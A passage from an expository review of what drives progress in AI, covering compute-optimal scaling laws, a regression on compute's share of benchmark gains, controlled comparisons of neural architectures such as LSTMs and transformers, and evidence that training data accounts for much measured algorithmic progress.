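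The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. For Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Limited data added about five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did. DeepMind therefore used the same amount of compute as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

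The best split minimises the last two terms while 6 × N × D stays fixed. At that point, 1% more weights and 1% more data would lower the loss equally. Writing α for the exponent of N and β for the exponent of D, this gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the optimal number of weights and the optimal amount of data both grow as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute means ten times as much of each. Hoffmann's team estimated the split in three ways, and each result was close to equal. With an equal split, the ratio of data to weights stays at roughly 20 tokens per weight at every compute budget.

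The 20-to-1 ratio is an empirical result for particular data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that, with both exponents near 0.35, this ratio requires the constant above D to be about 2.85 times the one above N. Hoffmann's formula has nearly equal constants but unequal exponents, so it favours even smaller models than the 20-to-1 rule does. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio.

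Kaplan's mistake came from how the experiments were run and analysed, not from the design of the transformer. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lower the loss further. Kaplan's team scheduled this slowdown for one fixed length of training and used losses from partway through as the results for shorter runs, before the slowdown had taken full effect. As Hoffmann and colleagues explain, this made short runs look worse than they should have. At small compute budgets, small models trained for longer therefore looked best, and because the bias faded as budgets grew, the ideal model size seemed to rise too quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that also traces the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models and the decision not to count embeddings.

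To test the correction to Kaplan's law, Hoffmann's team trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The model with 2.8 billion weights did better than the one with 4.7 billion, which is about the optimal size under Kaplan's law. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects.

Gopher and Chinchilla have the same architecture apart from their size, so architecture can't explain Chinchilla's gain over Gopher. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer, and a more precise stored copy of its weights. In a test on a much smaller model, the new optimizer and the more precise copy helped on their own.

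Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected split had a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 at typical 2023 budgets, and that the gain grows with scale. That is a little less than one year's growth in training compute. The correction supports Sutton's argument insofar as it required no new mechanism. But compute alone didn't produce the gain, since for two years an error in a fitted curve led developers to waste much of the compute they used to train the largest models.

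Both laws are now mostly of historical interest. Hoffmann's rule minimises training compute but does not account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for training. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as in training, running it has taken more compute than training it, and a smaller model trained for longer would have used less compute overall.

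*More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) describes models, notably Meta's Llama 3, trained on about ten times the tokens that Hoffmann's rule recommends for their size. If both exponents are 0.35, such a model needs about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss as a model that follows the rule, but it has only 40% as many weights. The extra compute is modest, which may be why the paper's preliminary results suggest that performance depends mostly on total compute, however a laboratory divides it between model size and data.

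### Compute's share of recent progress

The scaling laws predict the loss on a fixed kind of text. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to explain differences in test scores between models that companies had actually released. Their sample is 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of open models. The main test is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted this regression:

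log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The release period captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures firm-specific technique, the "secret sauce" of the title, which includes data and fine-tuning as well as network design. The remainder is specific to each model. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

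Across the whole sample, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14–18%, and the release period only a few percent. Nearly half was specific to individual models. Compute looks much more important if we follow only the best models over time. The table splits the change in log-odds for the top model and for the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, after correction for guessing.

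| Source of the change | Top model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold, and compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. The study's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, is rounded from compute's share of the top model's score at each date, which rose from 77% to 88%, rather than its share of the improvement.

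These frontier figures are uncertain. The compute behind GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and if the true amount were a tenth of it, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The coefficient of 0.79 comes from the whole sample, but the study's estimate for the larger half of the major developers' models is 0.47, which would lower the contribution to about 1.7 of the 2.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain everything.

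Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, with DeepSeek-V3 as the top model, and compute again came first. This check is flawed because it counts a mixture-of-experts design, which is an architectural choice, as an 18-fold increase in compute. They calculate compute as 6 × weights × tokens, and their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the model's full 671 billion weights. Only 37 billion of these are used for any given token, and using that number gives about 10^24.5 FLOP. The components they publish for this comparison also don't add up to the stated total.

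Technique is much more important for small models. The compute needed to pass the 15% mark fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when the sample includes small developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these savings are less impressive than they seem. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on the larger model's outputs, and the figure for Minitron appears to leave out the larger model's training.

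The study also leaves out reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues found ten such models. Including them lowers the estimate of how much progress at the frontier depends on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

### Five conditions for scaling

Millidge agrees that scaling works but doesn't think a laboratory can simply decide to do it. He argues that five things have to be right at the same time:

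1. **Objective.** A lower loss must always mean a better model of the data. Predicting the next word qualifies, because the only way to lower the loss is to predict better. A network that sorts pictures into classes can do well while ignoring most of what is in them.
2. **Data.** There must always be harder patterns left to learn. Simple data soon have nothing more to teach, and in very noisy data there is little to learn at all.
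3. **Architecture.** The network must be able to express these patterns and stay numerically stable as it grows.
4. **Optimizer.** Training must keep lowering the loss in very large networks. Millidge thinks this became possible only with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Gundlach's team likewise found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older method, stochastic gradient descent, when using large batches, though they cite another study in which careful settings almost closed the gap.
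5. **Infrastructure.** The software and machines must work at full scale. A bug that gives away a trace of the next word may do no harm in a small model, which can't exploit it, and ruin a large one.

He sums this up as "Scaling is not an operation but a regime". Making a network bigger is one of the easiest experiments in the field, so if size had been enough, researchers would have discovered scaling much earlier. On his account, they didn't because at least one condition was usually missing. He therefore restates the bitter lesson to say that as compute gets cheaper, the most valuable inventions are those that remove whatever stops extra compute from helping. This means the importance of architecture can change from decisive to minor between one decade and the next.

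Millidge also claims that scaling in the style of Kaplan and Chinchilla played "a relatively small part" in AI's progress, and that nobody now pretrains that way on web text. Those scaling laws assume a fixed kind of data, whereas laboratories have been choosing better data and adding RL. This seems to conflict with the regression, in which compute explains nearly everything at the frontier. The selection problem that Whitfill raised may account for part of the conflict. If the companies that spent more on compute also had better data, the regression's estimate for compute includes the effect of that data. Millidge gives a reason to suspect that the regression overstates compute's share, but he offers no measurements of his own and no better estimate.

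The evidence fits the threshold reading, that more compute brings large and fairly predictable gains once a good enough architecture and the other four conditions are in place. None of it supports the reading that any architecture would do, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams fitted their laws to transformers, and the regression begins five years after the transformer appeared, when practically every developer was using one. The margin reading, that effort on other factors brings more progress than effort on architecture, has some support for the largest models up to early 2025. For small models, the regression shows that better technique brings large gains, but it doesn't separate the effect of better architecture from that of better data.

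## What happens when the architecture is changed

Researchers have to test other architectures directly, keeping everything else as equal as they can, because scaling laws fitted to transformers don't show how another architecture would have performed with the same compute. Most of these experiments have found only small differences between good designs. The main exception is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which is large and probably grows with compute.

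### Recurrent networks in 2017

Amodei had first noticed at Baidu that bigger speech networks kept improving, and the company later studied the pattern systematically. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) cut large training sets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before. For each piece, they searched for the model size with the lowest error, then plotted that error against the amount of data. On logarithmic axes, most of the points fell on a straight line whose slope is the scaling exponent. A better architecture could lower this line, make it steeper, or both.

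In word prediction, the loss fell as a power of the amount of training text. The exponent was about 0.066, to within 1%, for two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which process each word in several successive steps. Doubling the text therefore lowered the loss by about 4.4% whichever network was used. The four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one, which roughly a quarter more text would offset. In speech recognition, two systems with quite different designs shared an exponent of 0.299. The exponent varied much more between tasks, at 0.128 for translation and 0.309 for naming the object in a picture.

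Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models reduce error but don't seem to change the exponent of the power law relating error to dataset size. If that is true in general, switching to a better architecture has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. A laboratory could then choose its architecture through experiments on small datasets, because the ranking would stay the same as the datasets grew.

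The evidence for this was thin. Only the word-prediction and speech experiments compared different architectures, while the image and translation experiments each used a single family of networks. All the language models were recurrent, and the speech system that used attention still relied on LSTM layers. The exponents also describe how error falls with more data, not with more compute.

Earlier in 2017, a group at DeepMind and Oxford had found another reason to doubt that new architectures were worth much. New recurrent designs kept setting records in language modelling, but each team used its own code and settings. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to find good settings for the LSTM, the recurrent highway network, and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. The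 tuner adjusted settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data.

The results below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result | Retuned, 10 million weights | Retuned, 24 million weights |
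|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM gained almost 11 points from better settings and went from last place to first, while the three retuned designs of 24 million weights were within 4 points of each other. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1 point was larger than chance would produce. The LSTM led by more on a second collection of text and tied with the highway network on a third.

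They thought the inventors of the newer designs had probably tuned them harder, which left the tuner less room to improve them. This problem affects the whole literature on architecture, because people spend more effort tuning their own design than the one they want to beat. Gundlach and colleagues found the same bias years later. Papers that introduce an improvement report much larger gains from it than later papers that use it as one baseline among several.

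Still, these were small networks trained on small datasets. They overfitted easily, so settings that prevent overfitting mattered a lot. In a modern pretraining run, which rarely repeats its data, dropout can even make the model worse.

### Changing parts of the transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but hardly anyone used them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) built many of them in one codebase at Google. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and with a few exceptions each variant had about as many weights or needed about as many operations. All the variants went through the same pretraining on web text. The team then fine-tuned them on tests of language understanding, summarising and question answering, and separately trained them to translate from English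 to German.

Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer), or changes that made the model slower or gave it more weights, as mixture-of-experts did. Some of the successful changes, including mixture-of-experts, had been invented in the same codebase that the team used for its tests. The team took this as a sign that a gain can depend on undocumented details of the implementation.

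The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. But unlike Melis and his co-authors, the team kept the training settings fixed for nearly all variants, so a change that needs a different learning rate to be useful will fail this test. The result therefore shows only that few changes work as drop-in replacements. Some of the others might have helped with more careful tuning.

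Tencent researchers repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They tested 19 changes, or 20 by their own count, which includes the unmodified baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion weights and trained on the same 23 billion tokens, and compute per step differed by no more than 0.13%. They scored each model by its average on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random starting points. Its average score was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

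After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two changes were significantly better than the baseline, and five were significantly worse. Softpick, which gives barely relevant words exactly zero attention, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which combines two placements of normalization, gained 0.7 points, but training broke down in all three attempts when the team scaled it up to 3 billion weights.

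Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to make the weights on all the words in view add up to 1, so giving one word more weight leaves less for the others. Sigmoid attention scores each word separately. Switching to it raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points, to 32.2%. At least for changes to attention, then, loss can fail to show large differences in what a model can do. Most of the measurements in this debate, including compute-equivalent gains, are based on loss.

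Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings throughout, and their passages were only 1,024 tokens long, so they would have missed improvements that help with long texts. They left out non-transformer designs such as state-space models, a newer relative of the recurrent network. Their results support the threshold reading for modifications to the transformer, but they can't show whether a quite different design would do better.

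### Images and Go

In image recognition, two very different architectures, vision transformers and convolutional networks, have been more evenly matched. Vision transformers cut a picture into small patches and treat them like words in a sentence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared them with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, after training both on about 300 million images. The vision transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers concluded that convolution helps when data are scarce but limits a network when they are plentiful.

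Convolutional networks later closed the gap with vision transformers. According to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), a modernised convolutional network matched or beat vision transformers of similar size after large-scale pretraining, and ran slightly faster. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a family of convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The networks followed a scaling law across this range, and after fine-tuning they matched the published results of vision transformers with similar budgets. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test.

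Smith and colleagues compared their networks with published results for vision transformers instead of training the transformers themselves, so they could have missed small differences. But a gap that widened with scale should have been visible, because the compute budgets covered a 275-fold range. Both convolution and attention therefore seem good enough for images. The early advantage of vision transformers apparently came more from being compared with an old ResNet design than from any limit on convolution.

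Networks that play Go also use convolution, because a Go board resembles a picture of 19 by 19 points. But in Go, architecture made a large difference. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by reinforcement learning, through games against itself. The earlier AlphaGo used separate networks of plain convolutional layers to suggest moves and to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both and added residual connections, which are shortcuts past each layer.

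Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested the effects of adding residual connections and merging the policy and value networks. They trained four versions, with and without each change, on the same games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, then played the resulting programs against each other. Residual connections added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about 600 more. A player who is 600 points stronger than an opponent should score about 97% against them.

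Not all of this is due to the architecture in the strict sense, because the networks with residual connections were also larger, with 20 blocks of layers where the plain ones had 12. Arguably, though, the residual connections are what make so many layers trainable. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately than the separate ones and was better only at judging who would win, so choosing a design by its accuracy at predicting moves would have meant choosing the weaker player.

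Because this experiment used a fixed set of training games, it cannot show whether architecture would have a larger effect in a full reinforcement-learning run. It could, because a stronger network also plays better games, which become the training data for the next version.

### Rankings that change with scale

The experiments described so far mostly compared designs at one size or within one family. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The ten included the ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts version, networks that use convolution on text, and MLP-Mixers, which have neither attention nor convolution.

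Tay and colleagues concluded that architecture is an important consideration in scaling, although people sometimes cite their work as another sign that it hardly matters. The best architecture at one size was not always the best at another. This conflicts with the hope, raised by the Baidu experiments, that small tests are enough to identify the best architecture. A laboratory that relies on such tests may adopt a design that stops improving soon after the test ends.

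### Why an LSTM uses extra compute poorly

The LSTM has two weaknesses that become more serious as networks and texts grow. One is that its memory has a fixed size. A layer with 1,024 memory cells has to store everything it retains about a text in those cells, whether it has read ten words or 10,000. What it keeps at each word depends only on the text so far, so it may discard something that later words make relevant. If a novel mentions a key in chapter one and a locked door in chapter nine, the layer can connect them only if its cells still hold information about the key.

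Enlarging an LSTM's memory requires disproportionately more compute. A layer with *h* cells has about 8*h*² weights and uses each of them once per word, so doubling the memory quadruples the arithmetic, and a hundred times the compute per word allows only ten times the memory.

Attention avoids the problem by keeping a separate record of every word, so it doesn't have to discard information in advance. For each word, a transformer layer of width 1,024 stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, called the key and the value. After 1,000 words it has stored about two million numbers, compared with 1,024 in the LSTM's cells. When the layer processes the word "door", it compares that word with the keys of all the earlier words and draws mostly on the values of those that match, such as the word "key".

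This has a drawback too. Each new word is compared with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The LSTM's other weakness is that it reads text one word at a time, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 successive steps. A 24-layer transformer needs 24 main steps, each handling all 1,000 words at once. Modern AI chips are fast only when they do many multiplications at the same time, so an LSTM processing a single passage leaves them mostly idle. Processing many passages in parallel can keep the chips busy, but beyond a certain number, adding more passages to each update hardly speeds up learning.

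Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs kept up with transformers early in a passage but fell behind later, which fits the explanation that LSTMs are limited by their memory. LSTMs are also slower because they process tokens in order, but such comparisons count operations rather than time, so a gap measured in FLOP understates the transformer's practical advantage.

### How large the gap is

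Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap in FLOP by training transformers and LSTMs on the same web text. In the latest version of their paper, the transformers have 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

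| Where they compare the two | How much more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| At a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| At a loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| At the compute frontier of 2017 | about 77 times |
| At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their frontier for 2023 | 352 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. With these exponents, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute. It grew 4.6-fold between the 2017 and 2023 budgets, even though the calculation assumes neither design improved.

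The team also tried to reconstruct all the efficiency gains up to 2023 from individual inventions. Their total is about 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate that Ho and his co-authors derived from past models. The switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 72%. The Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts and smaller changes to the transformer account for the rest. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold and somewhat smaller gaps at the two loss levels, so older discussions of this work quote different numbers.

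Changes made to the transformer after 2017 barely affected the exponent. When Gundlach's team undid four of them at once, including the newer activation function and the newer way of marking each word's position, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Switching the optimizer also made little difference. The 2017 claim that better models shift the curve without changing its slope therefore holds up well for improvements within the transformer family, but it seems to fail for the most important change, the switch to the transformer itself.

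### How far to trust it

The 352-fold figure relies on extending the fitted line about 60,000-fold in compute beyond the experiments. The line itself covers only about a 20-fold range, up to the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP needed to train a transformer with 29 million weights on 40 tokens per weight. Over so long an extrapolation, small errors in the slope change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, while keeping the measured gap at 10¹⁶ FLOP, their reconstructed total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

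The comparison may also have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but took most of the LSTMs' other settings from those Melis and his co-authors had found for a network of 10 million weights on a much smaller dataset. Melis's results show how much good settings can improve an LSTM. The training signal also reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTMs, while the transformers' attention covered all 128 tokens of a passage. Laboratories have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has made a comparable effort for large LSTMs, so we don't know how well a carefully tuned one would perform.

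The team also made some choices that helped the LSTM. They removed dropout, which lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test, and used a single layer after finding that two did worse. Passages of 128 tokens are short enough to hide much of the LSTM's memory problem, so the gap could well be larger with longer passages.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two other studies, with mixed results. In speech, Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. In translation, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between transformers and a hybrid of transformer and LSTM layers, but the hybrid already has attention, so it may not share the LSTM's weakness. Much of scaling-law theory holds that the exponent depends mainly on the data, which would make a large effect of architecture surprising.

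The gap probably widens with compute, since there is a clear mechanism and the trend appears in two kinds of data, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The widening gap is the best evidence against the any-architecture reading, which is compatible with a constant handicap but not a growing one. This evidence covers only the classic LSTM, though. Gundlach's team left out recurrent designs from after 2018, some of which can process a whole passage in parallel during training, so their experiments don't rule out recurrence in general.

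### The dispute over what came later

If the transformer was a threshold, progress in architecture since then should have been modest, and Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it was. He estimates a gain of at most about tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, by multiplying three guesses: 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller improvements that Gundlach's team examined, and 2× for tricks they didn't cover.

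A reader of an earlier version, in which Byrnes had guessed only 3× to 5×, objected that the estimate depended too heavily on half a dozen tested changes when the field had produced more than forty. The reader listed techniques from DeepSeek-V3 and from Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that Gundlach's experiments never touched. They include:

- layers with hundreds of small experts, 384 in Kimi K2
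- a way of keeping all the experts equally busy without adding a second term to the objective
- latent attention, which stores a compressed record of earlier words
- predicting several tokens at once during training
- Muon, a newer optimizer

The objection is fair, and Byrnes raised his estimate partly in response. A member of Gundlach's team answered that these inventions were important but came after the period they had set out to explain. But the list doesn't show that the missing gain is large. The only item with a figure is Muon, at about 2×, and Muon is an optimizer, not a change to the architecture. Gundlach's tests also showed that the separate gains can't simply be multiplied, and the Tencent experiments suggest that many new ideas add nothing.

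Mixture-of-experts is the architecture change most likely to have a larger gain than estimated. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2× gain from several comparisons. One study of image models found slightly less. Another, of language models, reported 3×, but it didn't compare the best possible model of each kind at equal compute. All these figures assume a fixed number of experts. Newer work increases the number of experts as the model grows, and the team says the gain might then depend on scale. If so, a figure from small models would be too low for the largest ones, just as small tests understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

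The same reader pointed out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, matched two later families of transformers on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design explains the difference. Byrnes suspected the training data, which contained far more books. This tenfold gap between similar transformers is as large as his estimate of the gain from all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018.

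### Making compute and long texts usable

Some of the most important work on architecture since 2018 doesn't fit into this accounting because it makes a model practical, not more accurate. The clearest case is work on long texts. If each layer of a transformer with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 stores a key and a value for every word, that adds up to almost a million numbers per word. A text of 100,000 words then requires about 98 billion numbers, roughly twice as many as such a model has weights. The chips have to keep all 98 billion in fast memory while the model writes its answer.

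Each layer normally runs many attention operations side by side, each with its own keys and values. Multi-query attention makes them share one set. With 64 operations per layer, this reduces the 98 billion numbers to about 1.5 billion, but it lowers quality slightly. Later versions let small groups of operations share a set, or store a compressed form. Byrnes says these versions recovered most of the lost quality while still using little memory.

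Training on long texts also takes a lot of compute. A technique called YaRN adjusts how a model marks positions, so that a model trained mostly on short passages can learn to handle long ones with little extra training. DeepSeek used it to extend its model from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in about 2,000 training steps. Byrnes thinks such techniques are probably very important but knows of no good way to quantify their effect. A compute-equivalent gain is unsuitable here because, if the older design can't process a 100,000-word text on any affordable machine, there is no amount of compute at which to compare the two.

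People who believe in scale can cite all this as evidence that architecture work, from normalization to long-context techniques, mainly removes obstacles to using more compute and longer texts. Amodei said something similar to Patel about hindrances. This view describes most of the successful changes reasonably well.

Architecture still matters. A laboratory that had kept the LSTM could have bought the same chips, but it would have got far less from them. The transformer also learns more from each operation. Gundlach measured its advantage at equal FLOP, so keeping more chips busy can't explain it.

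Deciding what to do now depends on whether another change as large as the transformer remains to be found. Byrnes suspects that people usually get close to the best possible efficiency for a given kind of system quite quickly, given the available data and hardware. He reads the history of language models as weak support for this. But he makes an exception for a change to a different kind of system, which he expects eventually.

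The experiments that found small effects can't rule out a large effect from architecture, because nearly all of them compared variants of a design that was already dominant. Melis and his colleagues compared recurrent networks and found that the designs performed similarly. They took this as support for the view that such networks have very similar capacities, and that the apparent differences come from how easily they train. They published in July 2017, a month after Google's researchers introduced the transformer, which wasn't among the designs they tested.

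## Data as a driver of progress

Some of the gains that analysts credit to better methods may come from better training data. Betker takes this view to the extreme, claiming that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves. "Better data" can mean several things. Suppose the programmer with 50,000 recipes wants to improve her collection. She can increase its quantity by gathering another 50,000, its quality by deleting copies and recipes with missing steps, and its breadth by adding chemistry lessons and restaurant reviews. If she knows that judges will ask only for cakes, she can collect cake recipes to improve the match between her data and the test.

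These changes can work against each other. Removing duplicates leaves less text, and adding restaurant reviews may make the network more versatile but lower its score on cakes.

### Early evidence

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) reported an early experiment on data quantity. Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers, wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying to invent new methods, they tested how far existing ones would get with much more text. The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the training examples needed no manual labeling.

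Banko and Brill trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the same task. Accuracy kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of text, and none of the methods was near its limit at the million words that researchers normally used. Combining three of the methods by voting, a popular technique, beat the best single method on very small training sets but lowered accuracy on the largest. They advised the field to put more effort into large labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

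By 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. The text was full of errors, but Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, thought its size more than made up for them. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and well with millions.

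"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" favored a language model that was a huge table of short word sequences and how often each occurs. This suited the translation systems of 2009, but scaling up such a table could not have produced GPT-3, because it ignores everything outside a window of a few words. Neural networks later learned far more from the same kind of text. The article is therefore good evidence that data mattered more than the choice among the models of its day, but it does not show that this holds for later models.

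In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind six well-known breakthroughs:

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | under 1 |
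| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3, so he suggested that a lack of good datasets may have been what held AI back.

His method favours this conclusion because he dated each algorithm from its first ancestor but Watson's dataset from its latest update, which makes Wikipedia one year old in 2011. Deep Blue won mainly by searching on special hardware, and the Atari program generated its own training data by playing. Faster chips could also explain most of the table, since many old algorithms weren't useful without them. GPT-2 doesn't fit the pattern either, because its architecture was only two years old.

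### Millidge's argument

Improvements in data are easy to overlook in recent models because most companies don't publish their training sets. Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. He wants forecasters to count data separately from algorithms.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 had a larger dataset with vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks measure. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to this difference in data.

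However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because training a model of a given size on more data also takes more compute, and Qwen3 also went through RL. Millidge says he is fairly sure of his view from experience but presents no detailed evidence. He also accepts that some methods have helped, including RL with automatically checked answers, finer-grained experts and perhaps the Muon optimizer, and he thinks algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025.

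He proposed that a laboratory hold compute fixed and train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, to see where the gains came from. He strongly expected them to come mainly from the data.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule as well as architecture. The collections run from OpenWebText, which imitates the set of Reddit-linked pages that GPT-2 trained on, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from the whole web.

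Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and data at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best split between model size and amount of text. All models used the same tokenizer and read passages of 2,048 tokens. They compared the models using OLMES, a combined score from ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever training set resembled it.

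At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. Data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. These gains are fairly close to the 8 for data and 5 for the learning algorithm that Byrnes had guessed when he split up the progress from GPT-2 to nanochat.

The two gains multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The error bars on the annual figure imply a six-year gain of 11- to 20-fold, although Patel and Han think the true uncertainty is larger.

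This shortfall is surprising because the scores were nearly additive. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. But compute gains multiply only if those effects stay the same at other budgets. With a 15-fold gain, the 2025 combination needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 combination at 10¹⁹. If new data and new recipes help less in such small runs, using both will save less compute than the product of their separate gains predicts. Some of the shortfall may also be noise.

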